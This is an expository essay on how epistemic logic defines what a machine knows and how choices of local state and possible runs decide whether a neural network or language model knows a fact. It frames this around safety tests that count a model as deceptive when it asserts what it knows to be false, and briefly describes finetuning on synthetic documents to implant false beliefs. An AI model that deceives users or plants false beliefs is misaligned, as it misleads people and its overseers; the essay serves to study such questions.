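# Choosing the local state and the possible runs when saying that a neural network knows something

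## What does it mean to say that a machine knows something?

Epistemic logic is the logic of statements about knowledge. The philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright raised the idea in the early 1950s, and Jaakko Hintikka wrote the first book on it, *Knowledge and Belief* (1962). In the 1980s computer scientists began to apply it to machines, partly because engineers already talked about machines as knowing things. Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, give the example of a computer that sends data in packets. Its designers say that once it receives an acknowledgement, it knows that the packet has arrived and can discard its own copy. In the formal account that grew out of this work, which is now standard, a machine knows a fact when the fact holds in every possible situation in which the machine's local state is the same as it is now. The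 local state consists of the variables that hold the information available to the machine.

The account also applies to neural networks, the programs behind current language models. Before using it to decide whether a network knows something, someone has to choose which variables make up the local state, which situations are possible, and when two states count as the same.

These choices matter for any claim that depends on what a machine knows. Suppose that a safety test counts a language model as deceptive when it asserts p while knowing that p is false. An examiner can read the assertion and can often find out whether p is false, which is enough to establish an error. To establish deception, the examiner must also show that the model knew p was false, and nobody can check that until someone has defined "knows". Two examiners who defined it differently could agree about every number inside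 the model and still disagree about whether it had deceived anyone.

### Runs, points and views

*Reasoning About Knowledge* (Fagin, Halpern and colleagues, 1995), the textbook treatment, divides a situation into agents and an environment. An agent is any component to which the analyst wants to ascribe knowledge, even a message buffer or a wire. The environment is everything else that is relevant. At each moment every agent is in some local state. For n agents, the global state is the tuple (s_e, s_1, …, s_n), which lists the state of the environment and the local state of each agent. A run is one complete possible history of the agents and their environment, represented as a function from times 0, 1, 2, … to global states. A point (r, m) is the moment m in the run r. The run set, which the book calls a "system", is the nonempty set of all runs that the analyst counts as possible.

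The analyst also needs a set of ground facts, which are facts that do not mention anyone's knowledge, such as "register x holds 0" or "it is raining in Paris". An interpretation specifies which of these facts are true at each point.

Halpern and Moses add one more device, the view function. It assigns to an agent, at each point, a value that they call its view. The only constraint is that the view must depend on the agent's history alone, meaning its initial state and what it has sent and received since, so that nothing can enter the view without first having reached the agent. Two points are indistinguishable for the agent when its view is the same at both. For a single machine with view function v, the definition of knowledge then reads:

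A machine knows p at time m in run r, written K p at (r, m), if and only if p holds at every point (r′, m′) of the run set where the machine has the same local state, that is, where v(r′, m′) = v(r, m).

The book by Fagin and colleagues uses the local state directly where Halpern and Moses use the view, and the two definitions agree if the view function returns the local state. Writing v keeps the choice of local state explicit. Two points are "indistinguishable" if the machine's view is the same at both, whether or not the machine has tried to tell them apart. The points may belong to different runs or to different times in one run, since a machine without a clock can be in the same state at noon and at midnight.

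Fagin and colleagues illustrate the definition with a sender that must send one bit, 0 or 1, over a line that may lose any message. The sender repeats the bit every round until an acknowledgement arrives. The receiver sends an acknowledgement in every round after it gets the bit. In the book's model, the receiver has three local states: nothing yet, 0, and 1. The sender has four: 0 or 1, each with or without an acknowledgement. Whenever the sender's state includes an acknowledgement, the receiver has the bit, so the sender knows that the receiver has it. The receiver never knows that an acknowledgement got through, because its state is the same before and after that happens. Even if it remembered more, it could not tell whether a silent line meant that the sender had stopped or that the line had lost the sender's messages.

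If the run set includes only runs in which the line never loses two of the sender's messages in a row, a receiver whose state records what came in each round would know, after two silent rounds, that the sender had stopped and therefore had its acknowledgement. A receiver with only the three states still would not know this. Both the state and the run set had to change for the receiver to gain this knowledge. Even in this toy example, the analyst must decide whether the sender's state should count how often it has sent the bit, and whether that state should contain the protocol itself. Fagin and colleagues call describing all the runs "far more of an art than a science".

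### The properties called S5

Two points are indistinguishable exactly when the view function takes the same value at both, so indistinguishability is an equivalence relation. It is reflexive (every point has the same view as itself), symmetric (if x has the same view as y, then y has the same view as x) and transitive (if x has the same view as y and y has the same view as z, then x has the same view as z). It therefore sorts the points into separate groups, one for each view, and K p holds at a point when p is true at every point in its group.

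Five properties of K follow, and Fagin and colleagues prove each of them. Logicians call the system to which they belong S5.

| Property | Formula | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution | if K p and K(p → q), then K q | the words "at every point" |
| Generalization | if p holds at every point of the run set, so does K p | the words "at every point" |
| Truth | if K p, then p | reflexivity |
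| Positive introspection | if K p, then K K p | transitivity |
| Negative introspection | if not K p, then K(not K p) | symmetry and transitivity |

The last three are easy to see in terms of groups. A point lies in its own group, so whatever holds throughout the group holds at the point, and nothing false can be known. Whether K p holds depends on the whole group, so K p is true at every point in a group or at none of them. If K p is true at one point, it is true throughout that point's group, so K K p holds. If K p is false at one point, it is false throughout the group, so K(not K p) holds.

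Philosophers have long doubted that human knowledge behaves like this, and they usually object to negative introspection. Someone who has never heard of a town does not know who its mayor is, and need not know that he does not know. Lomuscio, van der Meyden and Ryan acknowledge this criticism in *Knowledge in Multi-Agent Systems* and reply that S5 captures an information-theoretic notion of knowledge, which is the one that computer scientists and economists want. The reply is sound as long as "knows" is used only in that sense. "The machine knows p" then means that p follows from the machine's view, given the run set, and negative introspection is a harmless claim about groups of points.

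### Knowledge ascribed from outside

The definition does not require a machine to compute anything. Fagin and colleagues therefore speak of "ascribing" knowledge: an analyst does this from outside, and the machine need not be able to use the knowledge to answer any question. *What Can Machines Know?*, by Fagin, Halpern and Vardi, contrasts this approach with an older one in artificial intelligence, which ascribed knowledge on the basis of sentences or other symbolic structures stored in the machine, such as an entry that means p. In the newer approach, knowledge depends only on how the machine's state varies with the world, and no part of the state has to mean anything by itself.

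The drawback is that K ignores computing power. If a machine's local state contains a very long number that is the product of two primes, that number determines the last digit of the smaller prime. The digit is therefore the same at every point where the machine is in that state, so the machine knows it, even if it has no way to compute it. By the distribution and generalization properties, the machine also knows every logical consequence of what it knows, which is called logical omniscience.

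To get a notion of knowledge closer to what a machine can act on, Halpern, Moses and Vardi, in *Algorithmic Knowledge*, split the local state into data and an algorithm. An agent has algorithmic knowledge of p when the algorithm, given the data and the formula p, answers "Yes"; it may also answer "No" or "?". An expert and a novice at blackjack can therefore have the same information but different algorithmic knowledge. Because an algorithm can answer "Yes" wrongly, its answers amount only to belief unless one can show that it is sound. Soundness means that its answers agree with K, so K remains the standard for judging algorithmic knowledge. For a neural network, K p means that p follows from the network's state, but leaves open whether the network can use p.

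### From the complete history to a constant

Halpern and Moses consider several candidates for what a machine's view should include. The most inclusive is the complete history, which consists of the machine's initial state and every message it has sent or received, in order, with clock readings if it has a clock. With this view, a machine never forgets. At four o'clock it no longer knows that its clock shows three, because that is now false, but it knows that it once knew this.

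The machine's current local state is a more modest choice of view, and it makes forgetting possible. If two different histories lead to the same state, the machine in that state cannot know which one occurred. Any machine with finite memory will lose information in this way if its runs are long enough. The view can also be just the contents of memory, or just the program counter, the number that identifies the processor's next instruction. A machine whose view is the program counter knows exactly what is true every time execution reaches that instruction. For example, it knows that x is positive if the instruction is in a branch that the program enters only when x is positive and that does not change x.

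The coarsest view Halpern and Moses consider has the same value at every point. Even with this view, a machine knows whatever is true at every point of the run set. So part of what a machine "knows" depends on which runs the analyst treats as possible and not on the machine's state.

They do not choose among these candidates. They think there is no unique "correct" answer to what it means for a processor to know a fact, and that the interpretation should suit the application. The complete history is useful for proving impossibility, because a machine that cannot perform a task with all the knowledge its history supports cannot perform it at all. If a view that retains very little information is enough for the task, a designer may have found an efficient protocol. They also mention interpretations that use no view function, such as one on which a processor knows only what is explicitly in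 its database. Fagin and colleagues also deny that there is a "right" model of knowledge. Leaving the choice open is harmless when an engineer picks a view in order to prove a theorem about it, but less satisfactory in a test for deception, where people want to know whether the machine knew.

### A network with three inputs

A neural network is a program that turns input numbers into output numbers through a long series of simple arithmetic steps. Its weights are the numbers it multiplies by. Training sets them, and they normally stay fixed while the network is in use. Its activations are the numbers it computes in turning a particular input into an output, so they differ from input to input. The computation happens in stages called layers, and each layer works on the activations the previous one produced.

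A language model is a network that continues text. It receives a prompt, a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), and computes a probability for every possible next token. The surrounding software picks one, appends it to the prompt, and runs the model again. Most language models are transformers, in which a layer processing one token also uses activations from earlier tokens. Recomputing these for each new token would be wasteful, so the software stores them in the key-value cache. An analyst might take the prompt, the activations of some layer, the cache or the latest output as the view.

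A much smaller network shows what hangs on this. It has three inputs a, b and c, each of which is 0 or 1. From these it computes one activation, the hidden value h = 4a + 2b + c, and its output is 1 if h is at least 4 and 0 otherwise. The weights are thus 4, 2 and 1. Let the run set contain eight runs, one for each possible input, and consider the point at the end of each run, when the network has computed its output. Two values of h count here as the same only if they are equal. (Ruling out some of the inputs, or treating several values of h as one, would change the verdicts.)

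On the input a = 1, b = 0, c = 1, the hidden value h is 5 and the output is 1. If the view is the input itself, only one of the eight points has this view, and the network knows all three values. If the view is h, the result is the same, because the binary digits of h are a, b and c, so no other input gives 5. If the view is the output, the four points with a = 1 share it. The network then knows that a is 1, but it doesn't know b or c, because each is 0 at two of these points and 1 at the other two. With a constant view, all eight points are indistinguishable, and the network knows none of the three values. The table gives the results for all eight inputs together, where knowing whether a fact holds means knowing that it holds or knowing that it does not.

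| View | Points that share a view | Knows whether a = 1 | Knows whether b = 1 | Knows whether c = 1 | Knows whether any input is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the input | 1 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| h exactly | 1 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| the output | 4 | yes | no | no | only if the output is 1 |
| constant | 8 | no | no | no | no |

The final column shows that a verdict can vary from point to point under a single view. An output of 1 guarantees that a is 1, so at least one input is 1, but an output of 0 does not determine whether b or c is 1.

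Some facts are known on all four views. The network knows that the output is 1 exactly when a is 1, since this holds at all eight points, and that the weight on a is 4, since every run in the run set has the same weights. Even a constant view therefore gives the network knowledge of its own weights, for the reason that Halpern and Moses gave. The middle rows are more troubling because the network knows b on the view h, even though it then discards everything in h except a, and b makes no difference to anything it does afterwards.

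### Two laws for ground facts

The verdicts in the table only ever change from "yes" towards "no" down a column, and there is a reason for this. A view function v is finer than w when any two points that have the same v-view also have the same w-view. Anyone who is told the value of v can then work out the value of w, as one can work out the output from h. By this definition, the input and h are each finer than the other, because they sort the eight points into the same groups.

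The first law is that a finer view never removes knowledge of a ground fact. Let p be a ground fact that the machine knows at the point x on the view w, and let v be finer than w. Any point y with the same v-view as x also has the same w-view as x, so p is true at y because the machine knows p at x on w. So p is true at every point with the same v-view as x, which means that the machine knows p at x on v. Halpern and Moses state the important special case that the complete history provides at least as much knowledge of ground facts as any other view, because every view is a function of the complete history.

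The law does not compare two views when neither is finer than the other. In a puzzle that Fagin and colleagues analyse, three children may each have mud on their foreheads, and each child sees the other two foreheads but not its own. There are eight possible situations, just as the network has eight possible inputs, and the first child is like a network whose view is the pair (b, c). Such a network knows b and c but not a. If its view were the output instead, it would know a but not b or c. Neither view gives more knowledge than the other, so it would be a mistake to call either one "richer".

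The second law is that, with the view function fixed, shrinking the run set never removes knowledge of a ground fact. Let R′ be a subset of R, and let x be a point in R′. Suppose the machine knows a ground fact p at x when the run set is R. Every point of R′ with the same view as x is also a point of R with that view, so p is true there, and the machine still knows p at x when the run set is R′. In the unreliable-line example, forbidding the loss of two messages in a row shrank the run set, and a receiver with a full record gained knowledge. The point x must be in R′ because the definition does not apply at points that the analyst has excluded.

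Both proofs assume that p is a ground fact, meaning that its truth at y does not depend on the view or the run set. A statement that contains K does not meet this condition, and a network can lose knowledge of such a statement when its view becomes finer. For example, let p be "a = 1" and give the three-input network the constant view. The network does not know p at any point, so by negative introspection it knows that it does not know p. Now let its view be the output instead. At the input a = 1, b = 0, c = 1, the network knows p. "The network does not know p" is now false there, so the network can no longer know it. Shrinking the run set has the same effect. If the network keeps the constant view but only the four inputs with a = 1 are admitted, it knows p and no longer knows that it is ignorant of p.

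The two laws can fail only for statements in which K stands under a negation. Both still hold for statements built from ground facts using only "and", "or" and K, because one can repeat the two proofs for each K in turn, starting with the innermost. "Knows whether p" is such a statement, since it means "knows p or knows not-p".

This matters in practice for definitions like the one of deception, "asserts p while knowing that p is false", which contains K without a negation in front of it. If p is a ground fact, a finer view or a smaller run set can therefore change the verdict from "no deception" to "deception", but never the reverse. A finer view has the opposite effect on "asserts p without knowing whether p is true", which one might call bluffing. It can change the verdict from "bluffing" to "no bluffing", but never the reverse. Suppose that the three-input network drives a display that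 shows "b is 1" whatever the input. On a = 1, b = 0, c = 1 the display is wrong. If the view is h, the network knows that b is 0, so the case meets the definition of deception. If the view is the output, the network does not know whether b is 1, so the same display on the same input is a bluff.

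## Which variables count as the network's local state?

The three-input network offered only a few candidates for the view. A language model in use offers many more, some of them outside the network. Suppose a shop runs an assistant on a language model. The prompt begins with the shop's instructions, which give the closing time as six. A customer asks the assistant to think of a number from 1 to 10. Like many models, this one writes working notes before it replies, in a scratchpad that the customer does not see. It writes "3" there and replies "I have one." The software then deletes the scratchpad from the prompt, and the customer asks, "Is it even?" The model can also open a file that gives the next delivery date as 5 May, but it has not done so.

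In this example, the possible runs cover every combination of two closing times in the model's instructions (six or seven), ten numbers the model could have written, and thirty-one delivery dates in a file. Everything else is the same in every run. When the model begins its answer, does it know which closing time, number and date its own run contains?

### From the weights to the cache

If the view consists of the weights alone, it is the same in every run, so the model knows none of the three facts. If the view is the prompt, the model knows that its instructions say six. It does not know the number, because the ten runs that differ only in the number lead to the same prompt once the scratchpad is gone. It does not know the date either.

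A transformer turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and each layer then updates these vectors. Analysts often take the last token's vector at one layer as the model's state, because the model computes the next token from the last token's vector at the final layer. Before the first layer, this vector depends only on the last token and, in some models, its position. Here the last token is a question mark whatever the closing time, so if the state is taken at this point, the model does not know the closing time. At later layers, the vector can contain information from the instructions. If no two prompts produce the same vector, the exact vector gives the model as much knowledge as the whole prompt.

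If the local state is all the activations, for every token at every layer, the model knows exactly what it would know if the local state were the prompt. The activations include the starting vectors, which identify the tokens as long as different tokens have different vectors, so nothing in the prompt is lost. The activations also add no information, because the network computes them from the prompt with fixed weights, though this computation can put the information into a more convenient form. People who look inside a model for knowledge that its outputs do not reveal are therefore looking for something other than extra knowledge in the sense of K on an exact view.

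The network also computes the key-value cache from the prompt, so the cache adds no information as long as it matches the current text. It may not match if the software deletes the scratchpad's text but reuses the cached activations for the reply "I have one". The "3" was still in the prompt when the model wrote those three words, so their activations may depend on the 3, and the model may know the number although it appears nowhere in the current prompt. If the software instead recomputes the cache from the shortened text, the ten runs produce the same cache and the model no longer knows the number.

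### What the model writes and what it can read

The model computes its output probabilities from the last token's final vector, so the probabilities can't give more knowledge of ground facts than that vector does. They may give less if two different vectors lead to the same probabilities.

Sampled text is harder to rank by fineness, because neither it nor the earlier prompt is finer than the other. A single sampled token reveals little about the probabilities behind it, but it does reveal the result of a random draw that the earlier prompt did not determine. The prompt was the same in all ten runs before the model wrote "3". Halpern and Moses include coin tosses in a processor's history when a protocol uses randomness, and the sampler's draw is the equivalent here.

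*Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026) reports a small experiment in which the probabilities of a Classical Chinese language model reflected a difference that its generated text did not. In a test with 92 items, the model's average perplexity, which measures how improbable it finds a text, was 2.39 times higher for invented historical events than for real ones. Yet the generated text hedged more on questions that the model could answer, apparently because hedging phrases in classical texts are a matter of style. For the probabilities to give knowledge in the strict sense, no invented event could share its probabilities with a real one, and a difference in averages cannot establish that.

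The model knows that it wrote 3 while the scratchpad is in the prompt, and deleting the scratchpad removes this knowledge. If the software always picks the most probable token, the prompt determines the scratchpad, so adding the scratchpad to an exact view of the prompt adds no knowledge of ground facts. The scratchpad can still help the model use what it knows, and so add algorithmic knowledge, much as working on paper helps someone multiply two long numbers.

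Adding the unopened file to the view gives the model knowledge of the delivery date, which none of the other candidates provides.

### When each kind of memory forgets

Epistemic model checkers are programs that automatically verify whether a system satisfies a formula about knowledge, and their designers had to decide how much an agent remembers. Huang and van der Meyden (2013), in *Symbolic Synthesis of Knowledge-based Program Implementations with Synchronous Semantics*, define three views. Let O(m) be what the agent observes at time m. The observational view is O(m) alone. The clock view is the pair (m, O(m)). The view with synchronous perfect recall is the whole sequence O(0), …, O(m), from whose length the agent can also work out the time. Their tool, MCK, supported all three views, while three others they list (MCMAS, Verics and MCTK) used the observational view.

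For a language model, the natural observation at each step is the latest token. A transformer that keeps its whole prompt then has perfect recall. Many systems cannot keep the whole prompt, so they use a truncated window of the most recent tokens. A recurrent network keeps a state of fixed size instead of a list of tokens, and computes each new state from the old state and the latest token.

The table compares these for a stream of tokens, each "red", "green" or "blue". The run set contains every possible sequence, and the tokens so far are red, green, blue. The recurrent network in the last row records the latest token and whether the number of red tokens so far is odd.

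| View | Its value now | Knows that exactly three tokens have come | Knows that a red token has come | Knows that a green token has come | Knows that red came first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current observation | blue | no | no | no | no |
| Observation and clock | 3, blue | yes | no | no | no |
| Full history | red, green, blue | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Window of two tokens | green, blue | no | no | yes | no |
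| Recurrent state | blue, odd | no | yes | no | no |

The full history is finer than every other view in the table. The clock, the window and the recurrent state each give the network knowledge that the other two don't, so none of the three is finer than another. After two tokens, the window holds "red, green" and has dropped nothing, but the network still does not know that red came first, because the window would look the same if a blue token had come before them. A marker at the start of the text would help until it dropped out of the window.

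A transformer's cache grows with every token and loses nothing until the software removes entries. A truncated window loses each token at a predictable moment. A recurrent network can keep a fact for any length of time, but its state has a fixed size, so it must eventually lose some information. Suppose the state consists of 4,096 numbers of 16 bits each and there are 65,536 (2^16) different tokens. The network then has at most 2^65,536 possible states, and there are 2^(16n) possible prompts of n tokens. At 4,097 tokens the prompts outnumber the states, so at least two prompts of that length must lead to the same state, and in that state the network cannot know which of them it received. The weights determine which prompts lead to the same state.

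### Layers and attention heads as separate agents

So far the whole network has been one agent, but an analyst may also treat each layer or each attention head as an agent and ask what the group knows. Attention heads are the parts of a layer that bring in information from earlier tokens.

Halpern and Moses define several kinds of group knowledge. Someone in the group knows p if at least one member does, and everyone knows p if all of them do. The group has distributed knowledge of p if p follows from all the members' views together. Formally, the group's joint view is the list of its members' views, and the group has distributed knowledge of p if p holds at every point with the same joint view as the current one. Distributed knowledge is thus ordinary knowledge for an agent whose view is the joint view, and it has all the S5 properties.

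Suppose two heads read the inputs a and b, each of which is 0 or 1. The first computes a + b and the second computes b. When a = 1 and b = 0, the first head knows that exactly one input is 1, but not which. The second knows only that b is 0. Their joint view, a + b = 1 and b = 0, implies that a is 1, so the pair has distributed knowledge of this fact, though neither head knows it alone.

The next layer may not receive the joint view. In a transformer, a layer adds its heads' results into one shared vector for each token. Suppose one head computes a, the other computes b, and the network adds them into the same entry of that vector. The sum is 1 both when only a is 1 and when only b is 1, so when the sum is 1, a later layer that receives only the sum does not know the value of a, although one of the heads does. The sum is a function of the joint view, so by the law about finer views it never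 provides more knowledge of ground facts than the joint view does.

The analyst must also choose whether a head's view is what it can read or what it computes. Halpern and Moses note that when processors share one memory and base their knowledge on its contents, all the kinds of group knowledge coincide. Heads in the same layer read the same vectors, so if each head's view is everything it can read, whatever one head knows, they all know. If the view is what the head has computed, as in the example with a and b, the kinds of group knowledge differ. In a deception test, an examiner who asks whether any single part of the model knew the assertion was false can then get a "no", while one who uses the parts' joint view gets a "yes".

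### Criteria for drawing the boundary

An analyst defending one of these candidates needs a reason to include some variables and leave out others. One option is to include whatever the machine physically stores. This is easy to check, but it lets in information that cannot affect the model. For example, a server may log the arrival time of each prompt where the model can never read it, and by this criterion the model would know when each prompt arrived.

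Moses (2016), in *Relating Knowledge and Coordinated Action*, gives the rule of thumb that the local state should consist of the local information an agent may use when it decides what to do. He supports the link between knowledge and action with a theorem that an agent performing a conscious action knows each of the action's necessary conditions. An action is conscious if the agent's local state determines whether the agent performs it, and a fact is a necessary condition for the action if it holds at every point where the agent performs the action.

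To prove this, suppose that the agent performs the action at a point x without knowing the necessary condition p. Then there is a point y where the agent is in the same local state and p is false. Because the action is conscious, the agent also performs it at y, so p is not a necessary condition. Moses illustrates this with a cash machine that may pay only customers with enough credit. When the machine loses contact with the bank, it has to refuse even a customer who has enough credit, because it does not know that she does.

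Analysts can test a proposed local state by checking whether the model's actions are conscious, meaning that the model always does the same thing in the same state. If it does different things at two points where its state is the same, the state leaves out something the action depends on. The prompt fails this test when the software samples tokens at random, since the same prompt can lead to different tokens. The analyst can fix this by adding the random draw to the state, or by treating the output probabilities as the model's action and the draw as part of the environment.

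This test rules out views that are too coarse, but not views that are too fine. In the three-input network, the hidden value h and the output itself both determine the output, so both views pass, but they give different answers about whether the network knows b. Moses's phrase "may use" does not settle the question. It could cover only information that affects what the network does with its present weights, which excludes b, or everything that reaches the later steps, which includes b because a different threshold could have made the output depend on it. The analyst must also decide how far ahead to look, because an activation in the cache may not affect the next token but still change the tenth.

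A still wider boundary includes everything the system can fetch. The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in *The Extended Mind* (1998) that memory can extend beyond the body. Their example is Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who always carries a notebook, writes down what he learns, and consults it as readily as other people consult their memories. They count the notebook's contents among his beliefs. By analogy, the delivery date would be part of the assistant's state even before it opened the file.

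The action criterion excludes the file until the model opens it. Before then, the model's next token is the same whether the date inside is 5 May or 6 May, so it cannot yet use the date. Otto's notebook is a persuasive case partly because he consults it constantly. A file that the software copies into every prompt is similar, and there the two criteria agree. If everything a model could fetch counted, a model with a search engine would know most of what is on the internet. If the assistant told the customer that the delivery was on 6 May without opening the file, an examiner who included everything it could fetch would have to call this deception, while one who used the action criterion would call it a bluff.

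### How verification formalisms settle the matter

Researchers must choose what counts as the state of a system containing neural networks before they can prove anything about it. In *Verifying Strategic Abilities of Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems* (2020), Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues build each agent from a feed-forward neural network, which handles perception, and conventional control logic, which selects the action. They check these systems against a fragment of alternating-time temporal logic, which can express what a group of agents is able to bring about. A feed-forward network passes its input through the layers once and keeps nothing afterwards, so any memory that such an agent has must lie in the conventional part.

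Marta Kwiatkowska and colleagues make a similar choice in their neuro-symbolic games, in which a neural network classifies what an agent perceives into one of finitely many categories. The agent's local state includes the category but not the activations that produced it, so the agent cannot distinguish two images in the same category, however different their activations. This corresponds to the row of the earlier table in which the three-input network's view is its output.

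The reason for such choices is largely practical. *Formal verification of neural agents in non-deterministic environments* (Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues) proves that no algorithm can decide in every case whether an agent built from a feed-forward network will reach a given situation, if its surroundings can develop in more than one way. Limiting the number of steps makes the problem solvable. The local state can also include memory. *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti) treats agents based on recurrent networks and state-space models, both of which carry a state from one step to the next. Leaving the activations out of the local state makes the model easier to check, but doesn't show that the network lacks the information.

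### Facts that internal scores find and outputs miss

Experiments on factual questions show how much the choice of variables can matter. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models hold more factual knowledge than their outputs express. They used three models with 7 to 9 billion weights (Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B) and about 1,700 questions, each asking for a person's spouse or for something's maker, record label or author. For each question they sampled 1,000 answers from the model, added the correct answer if it was missing, and had another language model mark each answer as right or wrong.

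They then compared four ways of scoring the answers. Three used only output probabilities: the probability of the answer, that probability adjusted for length, and the probability that the model would reply "True" when asked whether the answer was correct. The fourth, an internal score, came from a linear probe on the model's activations, trained on other questions. For each question, they paired right answers with wrong ones and measured the share of pairs in which the right answer scored higher.

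The probe did better than all three output scores for every model and every type of question. Its average relative advantage over the best output score was 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. In 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced that answer in 1,000 attempts. Under stricter conditions, including a probability below 1% for the correct answer, the figure was 7.2%.

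One question was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine called B58, and Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761 and "Volvo" 0.012. Two of the six candidate answers were right ("Volvo" and "Volvo Buses") and four were wrong, which makes eight pairs of a right and a wrong answer. The right answer scored higher in three of these pairs by the answer's probability, in five by the "True" score, and in all eight by the probe.

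This does not conflict with the finding that exact activations add nothing to the prompt. Suppose each point is the question paired with one of the six candidate answers, and the fact is that the answer is correct. Each answer makes a different prompt, so if the local state is the exact prompt, the model trivially knows whether each answer is correct. A score reduces the prompt to one number, which can lose that knowledge. To three decimals, "Volvo Buses" and the wrong answer "BMW Group" both had a "True" score of 0.980, so if the local state is that score, the model does not know that "Volvo Buses" is right. It does know that "Volvo" is right, because no other answer scored 0.926, even though two wrong answers scored higher. Gekhman and colleagues' measure is therefore more demanding than K, because it requires the score to rank correct answers above wrong ones as well as tell them apart.

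Their evidence for hidden knowledge is also weaker than their definition requires. An internal score must beat every possible score based on output probabilities, but they tested only three such scores. The probe was trained on about 2,000 labelled questions, while the output scores had no training. They also used one wording per question, although their definition averages over paraphrases.

Whether a model recalls a fact depends a great deal on the wording of the prompt. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia without looking at activations. They counted a fact as encoded if the model could usually supply it when given the passage that led up to it, and as known if the model usually answered four questions about it correctly, two in each direction (such as where a band first played, and which band first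 played there). GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro encoded 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall between a quarter and a third of them directly. When models built for scratchpad reasoning used it, they recovered 40–65% of the encoded facts they had not known without it, but at most a fifth of the facts they had not encoded.

Calderon and colleagues suggest that seemingly hidden knowledge may be knowledge that the right prompt would bring out. In the terms used here, a different prompt is a different point with a different view. "The model knows p" could therefore mean that it knows p at the present point, or that it would know p at some point with a more helpful prompt. Their test does not examine internal states, so it cannot show whether Gekhman's probe was detecting the same facts.

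In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Ruscio and Thompson (2026) avoid the word "knows" because, they argue, reasonable tests of recognition give conflicting results about which facts a model has available. They test separately whether the first token of the correct answer can be decoded from the middle layers and whether the final layer ranks that token first. Using three decoders, they found many cases in which the token was decodable but another ranked first. Strengthening the correct token at the final layer made it rank first in most failures for most of the models, but most of the complete answers remained wrong. Information that an analyst can decode from a layer, and even push through to the next token, may not be enough for the model to produce the answer.

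Even when a model's internal states predict well whether its answer will be right, the information they carry may not be specific to that model. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) found that another model's states often predict this about equally well, because models tend to find the same questions hard. On factual questions where the models disagreed, a model's own states had an advantage of about 5%. It is also unclear what these states represent. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) reports that hidden states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something it has stored, and that some false answers, produced by strong associations, arise through nearly the same internal steps as true ones.

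## Which runs count as possible?

The shop's assistant could fail to know the closing time only because the possible runs included some in which the shop closed at seven. If the shop closed at six in every run, the assistant would know this on any view, even a constant one. Halpern and Moses add that on a constant view such facts are also common knowledge, so every processor knows them, knows that the others know them, and so on.

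An analyst who studies a language model usually varies the prompts and keeps the rest of the world fixed. Paris is then the capital of France in every run, so by definition the model knows that it is. A copy of the model with random weights also knows it, and so does a stone, which has the same view at every point. We therefore learn nothing about the model from the result that it knows this fact.

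If the weights are the same in every run, adding them to a view that consists of the prompt does not distinguish any more points, because points with the same prompt also have the same weights. This is true of any weights, trained or random.

Mathematical facts raise a harder version of the problem, because no possible run makes them false. *An Epistemic Foundation for Authentication Logics* (Halpern, van der Meyden and Pucella, 2017) addresses this problem for encryption. That a given string encrypts a given message under a given key is a mathematical fact, so on the usual definition everyone who receives the string knows what it encrypts, even without the key. The paper therefore admits "impossible" runs, in which the same string encrypts a different message. The receiver then knows which string has arrived but not what it encrypts. The analyst can still require that no two messages share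 an encryption in any run, in which case the receiver knows this too.

This works for encryption because the receiver handles only strings, and the analyst can tell what the receiver would do with the same string if the string meant something else. It is less clear how to do this when asking whether a language model knows that 91 is not prime. The analyst would need runs in which 91 is prime, and would have to say what the model's arithmetic would produce in them.

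### Letting the training data vary

For facts about the world, a more natural remedy is to start the runs before training. Suppose that the capital of France is Paris in some runs and Lyon in others. In each run, people write about France, developers collect the text, and training turns it into weights.

*What Can Machines Know?*, by Fagin and colleagues, describes systems of this form, though with sensors in mind. For each state e of the environment and each process i, it defines a set L(i, e) of local states in which the process may start. The set can have several members because a sensor may notice a fact on one occasion and miss it on another. For a network, L(e) would be the set of weight settings that training could produce in a world in state e, given different samples of the text and different random choices during training. If the view is the weights, a network with weights w knows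 p exactly when p is true in every state e whose set L(e) contains w.

The stone now has the same view in the Paris runs and the Lyon runs, so it no longer knows the capital. A network trained only on records of chess games doesn't know it either, if the games are the same whichever city is the capital. A network trained on French newspapers does know it, provided that newspapers from the Paris runs and newspapers from the Lyon runs can never produce the same weights.

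The training data have to differ along with the fact, because the same data and the same random choices produce the same weights. If the run set contains even one run in which Lyon is the capital of France but everyone has written that Paris is, and that run has the same training data and random choices as the actual run, then the actual network doesn't know that Paris is the capital.

On the account just described, the network knows the capital at every moment, even while it is answering a question about soup. An analyst who finds this odd can let the weights vary from run to run but include only the activations in the local state. The network then knows the capital at a given point only if the difference between Paris weights and Lyon weights shows up in the activations there.

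The analyst must also decide how far the Lyon runs should depart from the actual one. If Lyon had become the capital two centuries ago, almost every text about France would be different, and the weights would differ for many reasons. If the two worlds differ only in one recent decision that a handful of documents mention, training may well produce the same weights in both.

### Experiments that change the training data

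Developers usually train a large model once, so nobody observes the other runs. Researchers can produce some of them on a smaller scale. An early method compares models that did and did not see a particular document. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, trained hundreds of small language models, each on a random part of a text collection. For any document x, some of the models had seen it and others had not. The score for x is a difference between two averages:

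mem(x) = (average accuracy on x of models trained with x) − (average accuracy on x of models trained without x)

Accuracy here means how well a model predicts the tokens of x. The score is meant to separate memorization of one document from what a model would have learned anyway. Familiar phrases and common knowledge, such as the capital of France, get a low score because models that never saw x learned them from other documents. In terms of K, these runs differ only in which documents were in the training data, and the fact to be known is whether x was among them. A high score shows that models trained with x predict it better on average than models trained without it. For a model trained with x to know that x was in its training data, no model trained without x could have the same view.

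More recent experiments change what the documents state. In *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*, Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025) described a world in which some false claim is true. They had a language model write many documents that would exist in that world, then fine-tuned a model on them, meaning they continued its training on this new text. When they questioned the model afterwards, the method had worked for all but the most implausible claims.

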